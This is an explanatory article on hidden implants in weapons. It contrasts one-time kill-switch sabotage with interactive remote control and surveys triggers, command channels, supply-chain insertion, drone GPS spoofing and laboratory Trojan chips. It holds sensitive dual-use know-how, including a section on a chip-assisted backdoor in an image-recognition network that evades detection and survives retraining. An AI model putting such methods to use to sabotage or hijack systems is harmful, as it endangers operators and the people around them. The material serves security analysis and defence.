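# Hidden implants in weapons: one-time sabotage and continuing remote control

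## What the two kinds of implant are

A hidden implant is a function placed in a device's hardware or built-in software without its users' knowledge. Armed forces worry about implants because their weapons depend on chips and software that they do not make, often from factories in other countries. Implants could allow either one-time sabotage or continuing remote control, and people tend to confuse the two in public debate.

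An attacker could hide either of two kinds of implant in the same model of military drone. The first stops the motors when it receives a certain radio signal. The attacker can choose when to bring the drone down, perhaps in the first hour of an offensive, but cannot make it do anything else. The second lets the attacker change the drone's destination. The attacker could land the drone intact on their own side of the front, turn it back towards the people who launched it, or leave it alone for months and decide later. The second implant can also do most of what the first does, since the attacker could send the drone into the sea.

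The motor-stopping device is a one-shot implant, which carries out one effect that its designer fixed in advance and takes no further instructions. The device that accepts destinations is an interactive implant, which can receive new instructions after it is in place. Which kind can an attacker realistically have inside weapons that a military has already bought, tested and handed to its troops? And how much is each kind worth, given that the enemy loses the drone whether it is wrecked or stolen?

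### The parts of an implant

The device or weapon that contains an implant is its host. Some implants are hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry. Others sit in firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. Hardware and firmware implants can have the same effect on the host, but they differ in how an attacker installs them and how a defender might find them.

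Engineers who study hardware Trojans divide them into a trigger and a payload, and the same division works for firmware. The trigger is the date, condition or signal that sets the implant off, and the payload is what the implant then does. In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) explain that the trigger passes a signal to the payload, which changes how the chip behaves. They describe an ideal trigger as one that adds few or no components, depends on events so rare that ordinary use never produces them, and is easy for the attacker to set off but hard for anyone else. The payload has to connect to a wire that matters, or at least be near one. An implant in the drone's camera with no path to the motor controls cannot stop the motors, even if its trigger is well designed. An implant's authority is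 the set of the host's functions that it can operate from where it sits.

Payloads vary more than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2011), in *Hardware Trojans*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, sort them into four classes:

- changing what the device does, for example by altering stored data;
- changing its physical properties, such as its timing or power use;
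- leaking information;
- denying service.

A kill switch is the most extreme implant in the last class: it stops the device completely and permanently. Milder implants in this class drain a battery early or make a chip age faster than it should.

The same review classifies triggers by where the condition arises. Internal triggers respond to a state of the chip itself. The simplest is a counter that reaches a set number, which the computer scientists Waksman and Sethumadhavan call a ticking time bomb. Their "single-shot cheat code" is one secret value that activates the implant when it appears at a particular place in the chip. Their "sequence cheat code" is a series of values that must arrive in the right order, though other data may come in between. External triggers come from outside the host, such as a radio signal, a button, or a sensor that registers temperature or altitude. A few Trojans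 need no trigger because their designer has weakened part of the chip so that it wears out within months or years, though nobody can predict exactly when.

An implant triggered by a sequence of values is much harder to find by testing than one triggered by a single value. A four-byte value has about 4.3 billion possible forms. A tester who could try a billion a second would hit the right one within five seconds, provided the tester knew where to apply them. A series of eight single bytes has 256<sup>8</sup> possible forms, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and the same tester would need about 585 years to try them all. Testing takes even longer if the trigger also depends on timing. Beaumont and colleagues cite a small experimental design whose trigger combined certain key presses with certain intervals between them. Its designers estimated that testing would take around 3 × 10<sup>35</sup>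 years to set it off reliably.

### From a fixed date to free tasking

To tell whether an implant is one-shot or interactive, one needs to know about its command channel as well as its trigger and payload. The command channel is the path that carries the attacker's instructions to the implant and, where there is a return path, carries reports back. Beaumont and colleagues observed in 2011 that most published Trojans were simple designs with a single built-in attack, made for testing detection methods, and that researchers had given very little thought to how an attacker would command one. The main exception was a University of Illinois processor that King, Tucek and colleagues described in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*. It was designed to support attacks chosen later rather than a single built-in attack.

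Between the drone's two implants there are several intermediate designs.

| Degree of control | What the attacker still decides once the implant is in place | In the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date or condition | Nothing | The motors stop on a set day, or above a set altitude |
| One remote signal | Whether to act, and when | The motors stop when the signal arrives |
| Repeatable on and off | When each interruption starts and ends | The camera goes blind for ten minutes, recovers, and can go blind again next week |
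| Choice among preset effects | Which effect from a short list, and when | The motors stop, or the camera goes blind, or the battery drains |
| Free tasking | Anything within the implant's authority | The drone flies somewhere nobody had in mind when the implant was built |

These designs differ in how much information the attacker has to send the implant. A fixed date needs no message. A remote trigger needs only a message that means "now". The code for that message may be long, but its length only protects against accidents and discovery and gives the attacker no extra choice. An on-off switch takes one bit each time. Choosing among *n* preset effects takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so three bits are enough for eight effects. Free tasking has no such limit, since instructions such as a destination, a route and an arrival time can be any length. Something inside the host also has to be able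 to interpret those instructions and act on them.

A remote trigger alone does not make an implant interactive, because the signal only determines when the implant acts. For example, the booby-trapped pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 went off at a time that Israeli intelligence chose, according to *Kill switches*, an article in Eindhoven University's magazine, Cursor.

The middle rows are harder to classify. An implant with a switch or a short list of commands takes instructions after it is in place, so it counts as interactive, but only in a limited sense. A reasonable test of whether an implant is fully interactive is whether the attacker could get it to do something nobody had thought of when it was built, and only implants with free tasking pass. Whether an implant reports back to the attacker is a separate question, because one may leak data for years without taking an order,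 while another may take orders without confirming that it carried them out.

### Where an implant can enter

A chip goes through specification, design, fabrication, testing and assembly before anyone puts it in a weapon. Design alone gives an attacker several opportunities, because chip companies buy ready-made blocks of circuitry and design software from other firms. Dean Collins, then deputy director of the microsystems office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) that as long as a bought-in module does its job, no one checks what else it might do. One group of researchers considered a chip safe from tampering during final testing and after deployment, but Beaumont and colleagues argued that someone could retrofit a Trojan during testing or while the part moves through the supply chain.

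For weapons already in service, that disagreement is the important one. An attacker who missed the chance to plant an implant at the factory may be able to do so during maintenance. *Cyber Supply Chain* (2017), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined this risk. Around 70 percent of the electronics in a US weapon are obsolete or out of production before the weapon reaches the field. Repairs may therefore depend on parts from distributors, whose stock is harder to trace than the original manufacturer's. The Board's task force had also seen cases that "may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems" by this kind of insertion. These cases are uncertain evidence of attacks, because a defective part planted by an attacker can look much like one with a design flaw or an ordinary counterfeit.

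An attacker can alter some chips without replacing them. A field-programmable gate array is a chip whose circuitry is configured by its user after it leaves the factory and can be reconfigured later. Collins, in DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), called it the dominant type of chip in modern weapons and warned that someone could swap or reprogram one in the field. Firmware is also open to change because its makers expect to update it.

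### The "kill switch" debate

The idea of a switch that keeps a weapon from working goes back to the permissive action links of the 1960s, which guard against an unauthorised nuclear launch. *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* (De Luce, 2011) treats them as the original kill switch. They are not implants in the sense used here, because the weapon's owner knowingly installs them.

Fear of hidden switches grew out of the economics of chip-making. In the 1970s the US military bought about 7 percent of the world's integrated circuits. By 2005, when the Defense Science Board published *High Performance Microchip Supply*, the military's share was 1 or 2 percent and most of the leading factories were abroad. The Board warned that a foreign manufacturer could add hidden features that an adversary could use to disrupt military systems at critical times. It also said that neither electrical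 testing nor taking chips apart could reliably reveal such changes, and that a capable intelligence service would look for access throughout a technology's life.

DARPA responded with a programme called Trust in Integrated Circuits. Collins (2007) presented it at a symposium that March. The presentation, *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, assumed an adversary state with a modern chip industry, skilled people and patience. A week later, Brian Cohen of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, told Congress that the institute's studies had found plausible instances of real threats to chips, though he could not describe them in public (Cohen, 2007).

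In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and Syrian radar gave no warning. Bloggers decided that the radar's commercial processors must have contained a backdoor. In the version of the theory retold in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008), someone temporarily blocked the radar by sending the chips a preprogrammed code. Adee also quoted an anonymous US defence contractor who said that a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into processors that French firms used in military equipment, so that France could disable the equipment if it fell into hostile hands. Adee could not confirm this. The raid made the subject famous, but it cannot have prompted the DARPA programme, which Collins had presented six months earlier. Even if the radar theory were true, it describes a remote trigger with a temporary effect, not continuing control of the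 radar.

The programme's three tasks were to check chip designs, chips from untrusted factories, and field-programmable chips. It ran in three one-year phases, and in each phase the contractors had to examine more transistors in less time. Adee reported that in January 2008 three contractors received four identical versions of a chip containing malicious circuitry and had until the end of May to find as much of it as they could. Scale was part of the difficulty. Collins told Defense One that an attacker could do "very interesting things" with 1,000 extra transistors, which would probably go unnoticed among a billion. Firms that dismantle chips could find them, but that could take six months per chip.

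DARPA scored its contractors on the probability of detecting a change (P<sub>D</sub>) and the probability of a false alarm (P<sub>FA</sub>). An example in slides that Collins presented in 2007 shows why both are needed. Suppose a chip has a million transistors, two of them rogue. A test of individual transistors catches one of the two and wrongly flags four good ones, so P<sub>D</sub> = 1/2 and P<sub>FA</sub> = 4/10<sup>6</sup>. A coarser test finds only that a block of 2,048 transistors misbehaves. The block contains both rogue transistors, so P<sub>D</sub> = 1, but the test also flags 2,046 good ones, which raises P<sub>FA</sub> to about 0.002, some 500 times higher. According to OODA Loop's *Closing the Backdoor* (2008), a short analysis on a security website, the programme aimed to detect 90 percent of sabotaged chips with as few false alarms as possible.

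DARPA sought to detect any departure from the intended design, whatever its purpose. That was sensible for inspection, but it meant the programme didn't need to distinguish implants that stop a weapon from implants that command one. OODA Loop distinguished a kill switch that shuts a chip down from a backdoor that lets an intruder quietly copy data. This separates sabotage from spying, but the drone that accepts new destinations fits neither category.

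Sceptics had a fair case. David Lindahl of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told De Luce in 2011 that there was no evidence of remote kill switches in any weapons other than nuclear ones. He added that the Syrian rumour served Israel whether or not it was true. Few arms makers would want to build a weak point into their own product, and an enemy who captured the weapon might learn its secrets. James Lewis, a former US official, thought that fears of foreign chips that could disable or take control of a weapon might be overstated: "it's harder to do than it looks". These objections apply more to switches that a seller builds in than to sabotage by an enemy, who has no product to protect. Lewis's remark applies to both, but it treats disabling a weapon and taking control of it as if they were equally hard.

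Much the same argument has come up since. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by the chip maker Nvidia, calls a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. In March 2025 European newspapers asked whether the United States could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* collected the official replies. Belgium's chief of defence said that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". That is true but doesn't answer the question, because a jet that nobody can fly from outside could still contain a circuit that grounds it. The Swiss government was more careful and separately denied that anyone could "remotely control" the aircraft or "block" it.

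## What each kind needs from the machine it sits in

The Swiss government had good reason to issue two separate denials, because blocking an aircraft and controlling it require very different things of an implant. A weapon works only while many of its parts work together. A drone, for example, comes down if it loses electrical power, its motors, the sensors that register which way is up or its computer. An attacker who wants to stop it can pick whichever part is easiest to reach, but one who wants to fly it has to keep all of them working and also get orders to the part that steers.

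A one-shot implant has two requirements:

- a trigger that can reach it;
- authority over one function whose failure stops the host.

An interactive implant has a longer list:

- a command channel that stays open, or at least reopens, for as long as the attacker wants to give orders;
- a way to tell the attacker's orders from anyone else's;
- enough knowledge of the host's software for an order to have the intended effect;
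- authority over steering, firing or whatever else the attacker wants to command;
- usually, feedback on where the host is and what it is doing.

Distinguishing the attacker's orders from anyone else's is harder for an interactive implant than for a one-shot implant. The code that triggers a one-shot implant only has to stay secret until the attacker uses it. An interactive implant must keep working after its first order, which a defender may have recorded. A defender who can repeat or imitate that order can also command the implant, or use the order to find every other host that contains one.

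How much feedback the attacker needs depends on the command. An attacker can't steer a drone from moment to moment without feedback, but a drone given a new destination can correct its own course on the way. Feedback can also come from a source other than the implant. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) assumes an attacker who cannot see into the drone's controller but can measure the drone's true position from outside.

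Quintana, McCollum and Hill, three engineers at the chip maker Microsemi, similarly concluded in *Single Event Effect Hardware Trojans with Remote Activation* that a hardware Trojan set off from a distance would most likely cause a denial of service. A more ambitious attack, such as switching off a system's protections, would need the Trojan to work with code running on the host. They argue that such a Trojan is feasible but report no test, so their conclusions are informed judgement.

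### One drone, four places for an implant

The table takes a notional military drone and puts an implant in one part at a time.

| Where the implant sits | What it could stop | What it could distort | What it could command | What is missing for full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power converter | The whole drone, by cutting the supply | The flight computer's working, by disturbing its supply | Nothing | A command channel, authority over steering, and feedback |
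| Satellite-navigation receiver | Satellite navigation, after which the drone may hover or land | The position that the autopilot works from | The rough direction of flight, indirectly | The drone's true position, a model of how the autopilot reacts, and authority over weapons |
| Flight computer | The motors | The drone's response to its pilot and its sensors | Route, height and landing, plus weapon release if the same computer handles it | A command channel and detailed knowledge of the firmware |
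| Radio | The link with the pilot | Orders going up and reports coming down | Whatever the pilot can command, if the radio handles orders in readable form | The keys, if another part does the decryption, and any function that the pilot cannot reach |

An implant in the power converter is well placed to stop the drone but has no realistic way to fly it. In *Glitch in the Sky*, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether disturbing the power supply could have subtler effects than cutting it. They ran the fail-safe code from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, on a chip from a family common in PX4 flight controllers. This code decides what a drone does when it loses radio contact or its battery runs low. Some disturbances reset the chip, and others led the code to choose no emergency action.

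The researchers then simulated a flight in which they cancelled the fail-safe's decision by hand. The drone hovered when it should have flown home, but it still landed once the battery reached its emergency level. They mention hijacking in their abstract as a possible consequence, but their results don't show a way for an attacker to choose where the drone goes. At most, the drone could hover over the attacker's side of the front until it has to land there.

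The navigation receiver is a harder case, because a drone with a false position will usually still fly somewhere. The evidence comes from spoofing, in which an attacker sends false satellite signals from outside. Spoofing involves no implant, but a receiver that reported false positions would affect the autopilot in much the same way. In a June 2012 test, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys sent false signals from about 620 metres away to a small drone hovering 60 feet up (*Drone Hack*, 2012). Its navigation system computed that it was rising, so the autopilot made it descend.

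The team achieved short-term control in all three dimensions but stressed that it was limited. They wrote that making a drone crash is not difficult, but "fine-grained control certainly is". False positions prevent the autopilot from correcting its own errors, so the attacker has to take its place. That requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time, modelling how the autopilot will react, and estimating where the drone was meant to go.

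Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, did considerably better. In field experiments and simulations, they moved four models of consumer drone in directions of their choice, with errors of less than 20, 3, 10 and 9 degrees. To do this, they first worked out how each model behaves when it loses satellite navigation, which is the kind of knowledge of the host that the list above calls for. One of the four, the 3DR Solo, switches to a hover that doesn't use satellite navigation once it has detected enough errors, and it does not switch back by itself, so false positions have no effect from then on.

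So an implant in the receiver could steer the drone as well as confuse it, though it could not fire a weapon or point a camera. Steering may be enough for some purposes. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes that false positions could lead an aircraft into hostile territory, where an enemy could capture it. It also describes the usual defence, checking satellite positions against motion sensors or cameras.

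The line between distorting a machine's data and commanding the machine is also unclear for other sensors. In *SenTrojan* (2026), a hardware Trojan in a tilt sensor produced a false reading of 30 degrees that rolled a simulated aircraft to the right. While the Trojan was dormant, the altered sensors' readings were more than 99 percent similar to those of clean ones. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes interference with how often a drone's sensors update. One such change can make the drone veer off and crash, and a series of them can let the attacker control it remotely. A one-shot implant can produce a single false reading, but adjusting a series of them during flight requires a command channel and feedback, even though the implant sits in the same place and tampers with the same data.

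In the last two rows of the table, an implant in the flight computer can control the drone but may have no way to receive orders, while an implant in the radio can receive orders but may not be able to make the drone obey them. Full control may therefore require an implant in each component, or a single implant with a path between them. Beaumont and colleagues allowed for both possibilities, noting that a Trojan's circuitry may be spread over several components and that several Trojans may together defeat a system that looks secure.

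Sometimes the host machine already contains the path an implant needs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how researchers took control of a Jeep in 2015. They got in through an internet-connected component and crossed the car's internal network to reach the engine and brakes. If a drone's parts accept commands from one another as the Jeep's did, an implant can control much more than the part that contains it, and the table understates the danger.

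### How much information each kind needs

Two calculations illustrate how much the two kinds of implant differ in the information they need. Both use round numbers, not measurements of any real implant.

The first concerns a trigger that is a secret value of *n* bits. Suppose a tester feeds *N* random values to the right part of the chip. The chance that at least one of them matches is 1 − (1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is close to *N*/2<sup>*n*</sup> as long as *N* is much smaller than 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 64-bit trigger and 10<sup>12</sup> tests, that gives

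10<sup>12</sup> / 2<sup>64</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>,

or about one chance in 18 million. Sixty-four bits is only eight letters of ordinary text, the same length as the eight-byte sequence described earlier.

Short triggers are risky for the attacker. One proposed defence scrambles the data inside a computer so that a planted code no longer reaches the implant in the form that triggers it. But scrambled data looks random, and random data will eventually contain the code by chance. Beaumont and colleagues pointed out that a simple 32-bit trigger would probably go off within 2<sup>32</sup> cycles. The exact chance is about 63 percent, and a computer may run that many cycles in under a minute. The implant would then either show up during testing or disable the weapon at a time the attacker did not choose.

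The second calculation concerns orders. ITU's *Frequency sharing between unmanned aircraft systems for beyond line of sight control* (2011), a study by the United Nations telecommunications agency, allows at most 10 kbit/s for a pilot's orders to an unmanned aircraft and 320 kbit/s for the reports coming back. An hour of steering at that rate takes

10,000 bit/s × 3,600 s = 36 million bits,

over half a million times as much as the 64-bit trigger. An hour of reports at the full rate would add 1.15 billion bits. An earlier estimate by ITU (2009) put the command-and-control traffic of one aircraft at roughly 5,000 to 12,000 bit/s, so the order of magnitude holds.

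An attacker who only wants to change the route needs to send far less data. In one message format in the 2009 study, a position takes 46 bits (17 for latitude, 17 for longitude and 12 for altitude). Ten waypoints therefore take 460 bits, which a 10 kbit/s link carries in about a twentieth of a second. Even with twice as many bits for each position, the list would be under 1,000 bits.

Limited bandwidth is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an attacker could fly a stolen drone by hand through an implant, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could send it a new destination, because the autopilot does the steering. A host with AI on board might need even less instruction. But the short message only works if the implant has the authority to change the route and the message gets through when the attacker sends it. An implant triggered by a date needs neither that authority nor a message.

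### What stands in the way

A metal enclosure that blocks radio waves stops a radio trigger, but not an implant that waits for a date or an altitude. An interactive implant must receive messages from outside, because a clock cannot give it a new destination. Keeping a weapon off the internet protects it only partly, because people still carry data to and from it. GAO gives USB devices and compact discs as examples. An attacker might reach an isolated weapon that way, but only when somebody plugs something in, so orders would arrive late and reports might never come back.

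A weapon under radio silence may still be receiving, so a trigger or a short order can reach an implant in it. The attacker loses feedback, though, because an implant that transmits would reveal both itself and the weapon.

Encryption on a weapon's radio link keeps outsiders from inserting orders. It also prevents an implant from detecting a code inside a message if the implant sits in a part that handles messages only in encrypted form. This protection ends where the messages are decrypted. Shepard and colleagues note, for example, that encrypted military satellite signals are extremely hard to fake from outside. However, an implant inside the receiver could alter the position after the receiver had accepted a genuine signal.

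Encryption also fails if the host will accept unencrypted signals. After Iran captured a CIA drone in December 2011, some experts suggested that jamming the military signal and faking the civilian one might have worked, if the drone was programmed to fall back on the civilian signal. Shepard and colleagues considered Iran's own account of the capture highly questionable. Encryption doesn't affect an implant that cuts the power on a set date, because the implant receives no messages.

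Each independent safety circuit added to a weapon makes it harder to hijack but gives a saboteur one more place to block it. If a missile launches only when three such circuits all enable it, an implant in one of them can prevent every launch but cannot cause any.

Backups are a better defence against sabotage. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a proposal to give a flight controller a second board, so the drone can switch to a different version of the firmware if the first controller fails. Beaumont and colleagues discuss a related scheme in which modules from different designers do the same calculation and the system compares the results, though this takes a lot of chip area and power. Either scheme could defeat an implant that affects only one copy, but not the sabotage of a power converter that all the copies share.

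Restarting a chip regularly can also defeat some triggers. If the chip never runs longer than the period its makers have fully tested, a hidden counter never reaches the number that sets it off. Beaumont and colleagues warn that restarts do not stop radio triggers, gradual wear, or triggers that use memory that survives a loss of power.

Crews hinder remote control more than they hinder one-time sabotage. Pilots can try to restart a stopped engine, but they cannot replace a burnt-out converter in the air. If the aircraft turns the wrong way, they can switch off the autopilot and fly by hand, provided their controls do not run through the compromised computer. Shepard and colleagues had a safety pilot standing by in the 2012 test to keep the drone from drifting out of control. An attacker who wants to command a crewed weapon has to do it so briefly or subtly that the crew does not intervene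 in time.

Software updates can erase a firmware implant of either kind. A hardware Trojan survives them. One that cuts the power doesn't depend on the software, but an interactive one may stop working properly if it depends on details of the old version. The attacker then has to study the new version and get corrections to every implant. GAO similarly cautioned that weaknesses it found during a weapon's development may be gone by the time the weapon enters service. Updates also create a risk, because each one brings outside data into the host, and that data could include an attacker's orders.

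### Whether the weapon's own data link is enough

Many modern weapons, however, already have a command channel. A drone's data link carries the operator's instructions up and sensor and flight data down, as the textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency* explains. An implant that could use the link would have a channel and feedback without needing its own antenna. GAO cites the Pentagon's testing office as saying that any exchange of information is a potential way in for an adversary. GAO adds that weapons rely on outside systems for navigation and command, so an attacker might start with one of those.

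An implant in a drone or other networked weapon can use the weapon's own communications link, so failing to find a hidden radio doesn't show that the weapon is safe. Plenty of expensive equipment has such a link, though an unguided shell does not.

The link alone is not enough, though. The attacker has to get a message onto it, either by transmitting within range and defeating its encryption or by breaking into a system that sends data over it. The implant has to be placed where it can read that message and act on it. The legitimate operator is still watching the drone's flight data and will notice a change of course unless the implant falsifies that data. If the attacker shuts the operator out, the drone may treat this as a loss of contact and fly home.

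Remote control is also harder in war because armies jam enemy drones, and jamming that cuts off the operator can cut off the attacker's orders too. To get orders through, the attacker's side would have to leave the frequency open, which would let the enemy use it too. An implant with a date trigger works just as well under jamming.

An implant adds little if the attacker already has the keys and can send valid orders, because the drone will obey them anyway. It is most useful when the attacker can get data to the drone but cannot make it look like the operator's. The implant then has to make the flight computer accept the attacker's orders, so it must sit in the radio or the flight computer, and its designer must know the firmware well. An implant in the same drone's power converter could use the link only to time its trigger better, and only if another part passed the signal on.

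## Laboratory chips with hidden functions

An implant that redirects a drone needs much more from its host than one that stops the motors, but it requires little extra circuitry. This matters because a larger circuit would be easier to find. The evidence comes from malicious chips that researchers have designed and, in a few cases, built since the late 2000s.

### A fixed attack and a flexible one

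One early design from IBM was a hidden circuit for an encryption chip, about the size of 406 gates, the small logic units that make up a chip. After a set number of clock cycles, the hidden circuit turned off parts of the encryption circuit, which made the chip leak its secret key. IBM's researchers only simulated the design.

King and colleagues, the Illinois group whose processor was the early exception to single-purpose Trojans, considered this Trojan the best hardware attack they knew of, but a very narrow one. It could steal only keys for RSA, an encryption method, and only because its host chip already handled them. An attacker who wanted passwords, or keys for a different encryption method, would have to design another circuit and get it into a chip as well.

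They called this kind of implant an attack designed in hardware, and proposed designing hardware to support attacks instead. They reasoned that some effects are easy to build into a circuit and others are nearly impossible. A circuit that makes a chip fail after two years is simple, but one that accepts outside orders, searches a database, sends off the results and alters the logs to incriminate someone else would be enormous. Software does all of those things routinely, so the hidden circuit only has to let the attacker's software run without interference.

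King and colleagues added two such mechanisms to Leon3, an open-source processor with 1,787,958 gates.

The first mechanism added 959 gates to the processor, an increase of 0.05 percent. A processor normally keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory, but in the modified version a secret series of bytes switches that protection off. The researchers wrote a program that used this to give itself an administrator's powers without a password check or log entry. But the attacker first has to get the program running on the machine, where anyone who looks can see it.

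The second mechanism, which they called shadow mode, added 1,341 gates to the processor, an increase of 0.08 percent. It lets the processor run instructions that the operating system cannot detect. The attacker sends these instructions in an unsolicited network message. The operating system inspects the message and discards it, but by then the processor has stored the contents as hidden firmware. For computers without a network connection, the researchers suggested that a USB stick could carry the instructions.

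They wrote two attacks for shadow mode. One made the login program accept the attacker's chosen password for any account and removed itself once the attacker had logged in. The other watched for programs that ask for passwords and sent what users typed into them over the network. Both used the same 1,341 gates. The attacker could also send a different attack later, so shadow mode is fully interactive. The attacker sent commands and received data over the computer's ordinary network connection.

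King and colleagues loaded the processor onto a programmable chip on a development board, which ran Linux and had a network port. The administrator and login attacks worked on the board, but the team tested the password theft only in a simulator.

The hidden firmware left one trace, which was that it slowed everything else down by occupying part of the processor's fast memory. When it stayed active throughout a test, ordinary programs took 13 percent longer on average. When the attacker used it briefly to log in and steal a file, the slowdown was 1.34 percent, compared with 1.32 percent for an intruder who did the same with the real password. An interactive implant that runs only occasionally is therefore much harder to notice than one that runs constantly. In a flight computer with little time to spare between corrections, a constant 13 percent slowdown might well cause noticeable problems.

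Shadow mode needed about 3.3 times as many gates as IBM's key-stealing circuit, but the difference of 935 gates is about 0.05 percent of its host, a Leon3 processor. Shadow mode could be small because most of what the attack uses is not in the added circuit. The attacker's firmware arrives later as data and takes up no gates, and the host, already a complete computer, supplies the memory, arithmetic and network connection.

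### A Trojan in manufactured silicon

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a Trojan built into a chip at the factory, rather than one added to a programmable chip on a development board. The chip was a version of the OR1200, another open-source processor, and the paper calls it the first openly malicious processor that anyone had fabricated.

The researchers assumed an attacker inside the factory who receives a finished layout and cannot enlarge the chip or move anything on it, so the implant had to fit into leftover space. It needed as little as one added gate and took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area. An earlier digital design with the same effect needed 25 gates.

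The saving came from an analogue trigger, which responds to a gradual build-up of electrical charge instead of counting events as a digital trigger would. The charge builds up when a program repeats an unusual operation many times in quick succession, and drains away if the repetition stops. When the charge is high enough, the implant switches the processor into its privileged mode, in which a program may do anything.

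The Trojan worked in all ten chips that the team tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary test programs, chosen to exercise different parts of the processor, did not set it off at any of those temperatures. In simulation, the trigger drew at most half a microwatt. The team's power measurements of the whole processor varied by about three microwatts either way, so a tester looking for unusual power use would have had little chance of noticing the trigger.

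This implant is hard to classify. Its designers fixed its single effect in advance, so on a strict reading it is a one-shot implant, although the attacker can use it repeatedly. But that effect gives control of the machine to any program the attacker chooses to run. The 959-gate mechanism in the Illinois processor is hard to classify for the same reason.

The usefulness of such an implant depends on whether the attacker can get a program onto the host. That is easy on a server that many customers share, but a missile's computer may run only the software that its maker installed. Yang and colleagues point out that most innocent software behaves the same with or without privileges, so the missile would fly as before even if the implant granted them. Their experiment doesn't show how an attacker would deliver the program, because they loaded theirs through a laboratory test interface.

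### Newer designs with a fixed effect

Recent research has found new places to hide implants more than new functions for them. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split an implant between a neural network that recognises images and the chip that runs it. They altered at most three of the network's neurons to respond unusually strongly when a small square appears in the picture. The network still gives the right answer, but a hidden circuit in the chip detects the strong response and changes the answer to one the attacker chose in advance.

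The backdoor is split between the network and the chip so that someone who inspects only the network finds nothing wrong with it. Without the malicious chip, the network gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6 percent of pictures containing the square. With the chip, the single-neuron version gave that answer every time on four sets of test images, which included handwritten digits and traffic signs. The version that spreads the signal over three neurons had a success rate in the mid-90s, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026). Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 2.6 percent.

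Two standard tools for detecting tampered networks missed the backdoor. Retraining the network can remove ordinary backdoors, but this one still worked afterward, even in a run where the defender had real examples of the trigger.

The added circuitry took up at most about a tenth of a percent of the chip's area. On one of the three chip designs, it raised power use by about one percent, and the three-neuron version raised it by a few percent. These figures come from design software, because the team did not manufacture a chip. Amgain and colleagues cite a backdoor in a military-grade programmable chip as evidence that such attackers exist, though that case is disputed.

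In a weapon, a trigger of this kind would arrive through the camera, so neither jamming nor a sealed metal case would block it. However, it can carry only one command. The researchers describe a version whose payload could be adjusted while the chip is in use, but they tested only the version with a fixed payload.

Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, hid their implants one level further down, inside standard cells. These are ready-made blocks that each carry out a simple logical operation. Designers assemble chips from a library of these cells, which usually comes from someone else. In this attack, the supplier has tampered with the inside of a few cells. The designer's plan of how the cells connect still looks correct, but after a rare sequence of events an altered cell starts giving wrong output.

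The team tried this on four designs with 1,990 to 160,756 gates, altering 10 or 20 cells in each. The added area ranged from 3.63 percent in the smallest design to 0.03 percent in the largest. Altering 100 cells in a mid-sized design increased its area by about 11.5 percent, which would be hard to overlook.

Random testing with up to 100,000 inputs did not reveal the Trojans, nor did machine learning, a formal comparison with the clean design, or methods that target rare conditions. These results are weak evidence that the Trojans are hard to detect. Most of the methods examine the plan of connected cells, which the attack does not change, so they were bound to fail. Nobody examined the cells themselves, and the team made no physical chip to inspect under a microscope.

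### What separates the prototypes

| Implant | Added circuitry | Host | What the attacker can still choose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's key-stealing circuit | 406 gates | Encryption chip | Nothing | Simulation |
| King and colleagues, memory access | 959 gates (0.05%) | Networked computer running Linux | Any program they can get onto the machine | Programmable chip |
| King and colleagues, shadow mode | 1,341 gates (0.08%) | Networked computer running Linux | Any firmware, sent over the network | Programmable chip, with one attack only simulated |
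| Yang and colleagues | As little as one gate (under 0.08% of area) | General-purpose processor | Any program they can get onto the machine | Ten manufactured chips |
| Amgain and colleagues | About 0.1% of area at most | Image-recognition chip | When to show the trigger | Design software |
| Saravanan and colleagues | 0.03 to 3.63% of area, for 10 or 20 cells | Four test designs | At most, when to trigger it | Design software |

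The size of a hidden circuit is almost no guide to how much control it gives. The largest addition in the table, at 3.63 percent, has one fixed effect, while a single gate gave an attacker's program full control of a processor. An inspector who found a few hundred unexplained gates could not tell from the number alone whether they would break the host or accept an attacker's commands.

Every prototype that let the attacker choose freely what to do was built into a general-purpose processor, which runs whatever instructions it receives. The one that accepted new commands remotely also had an operating system and a network connection. None of the prototypes steered, aimed or fired anything.

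The Illinois result therefore applies to some weapons more than others. Some drones contain a computer much like the one on the development board, with a data link in place of the network cable. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker could get hidden software running on those drones. It doesn't show that the software would then fly the drone, because King and colleagues attacked Linux, whose workings are public, while the workings of a military autopilot are usually secret. The experiment has almost no bearing on parts without this kind of computer, such as a power converter or a fuse.

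### Finding changes in manufactured chips

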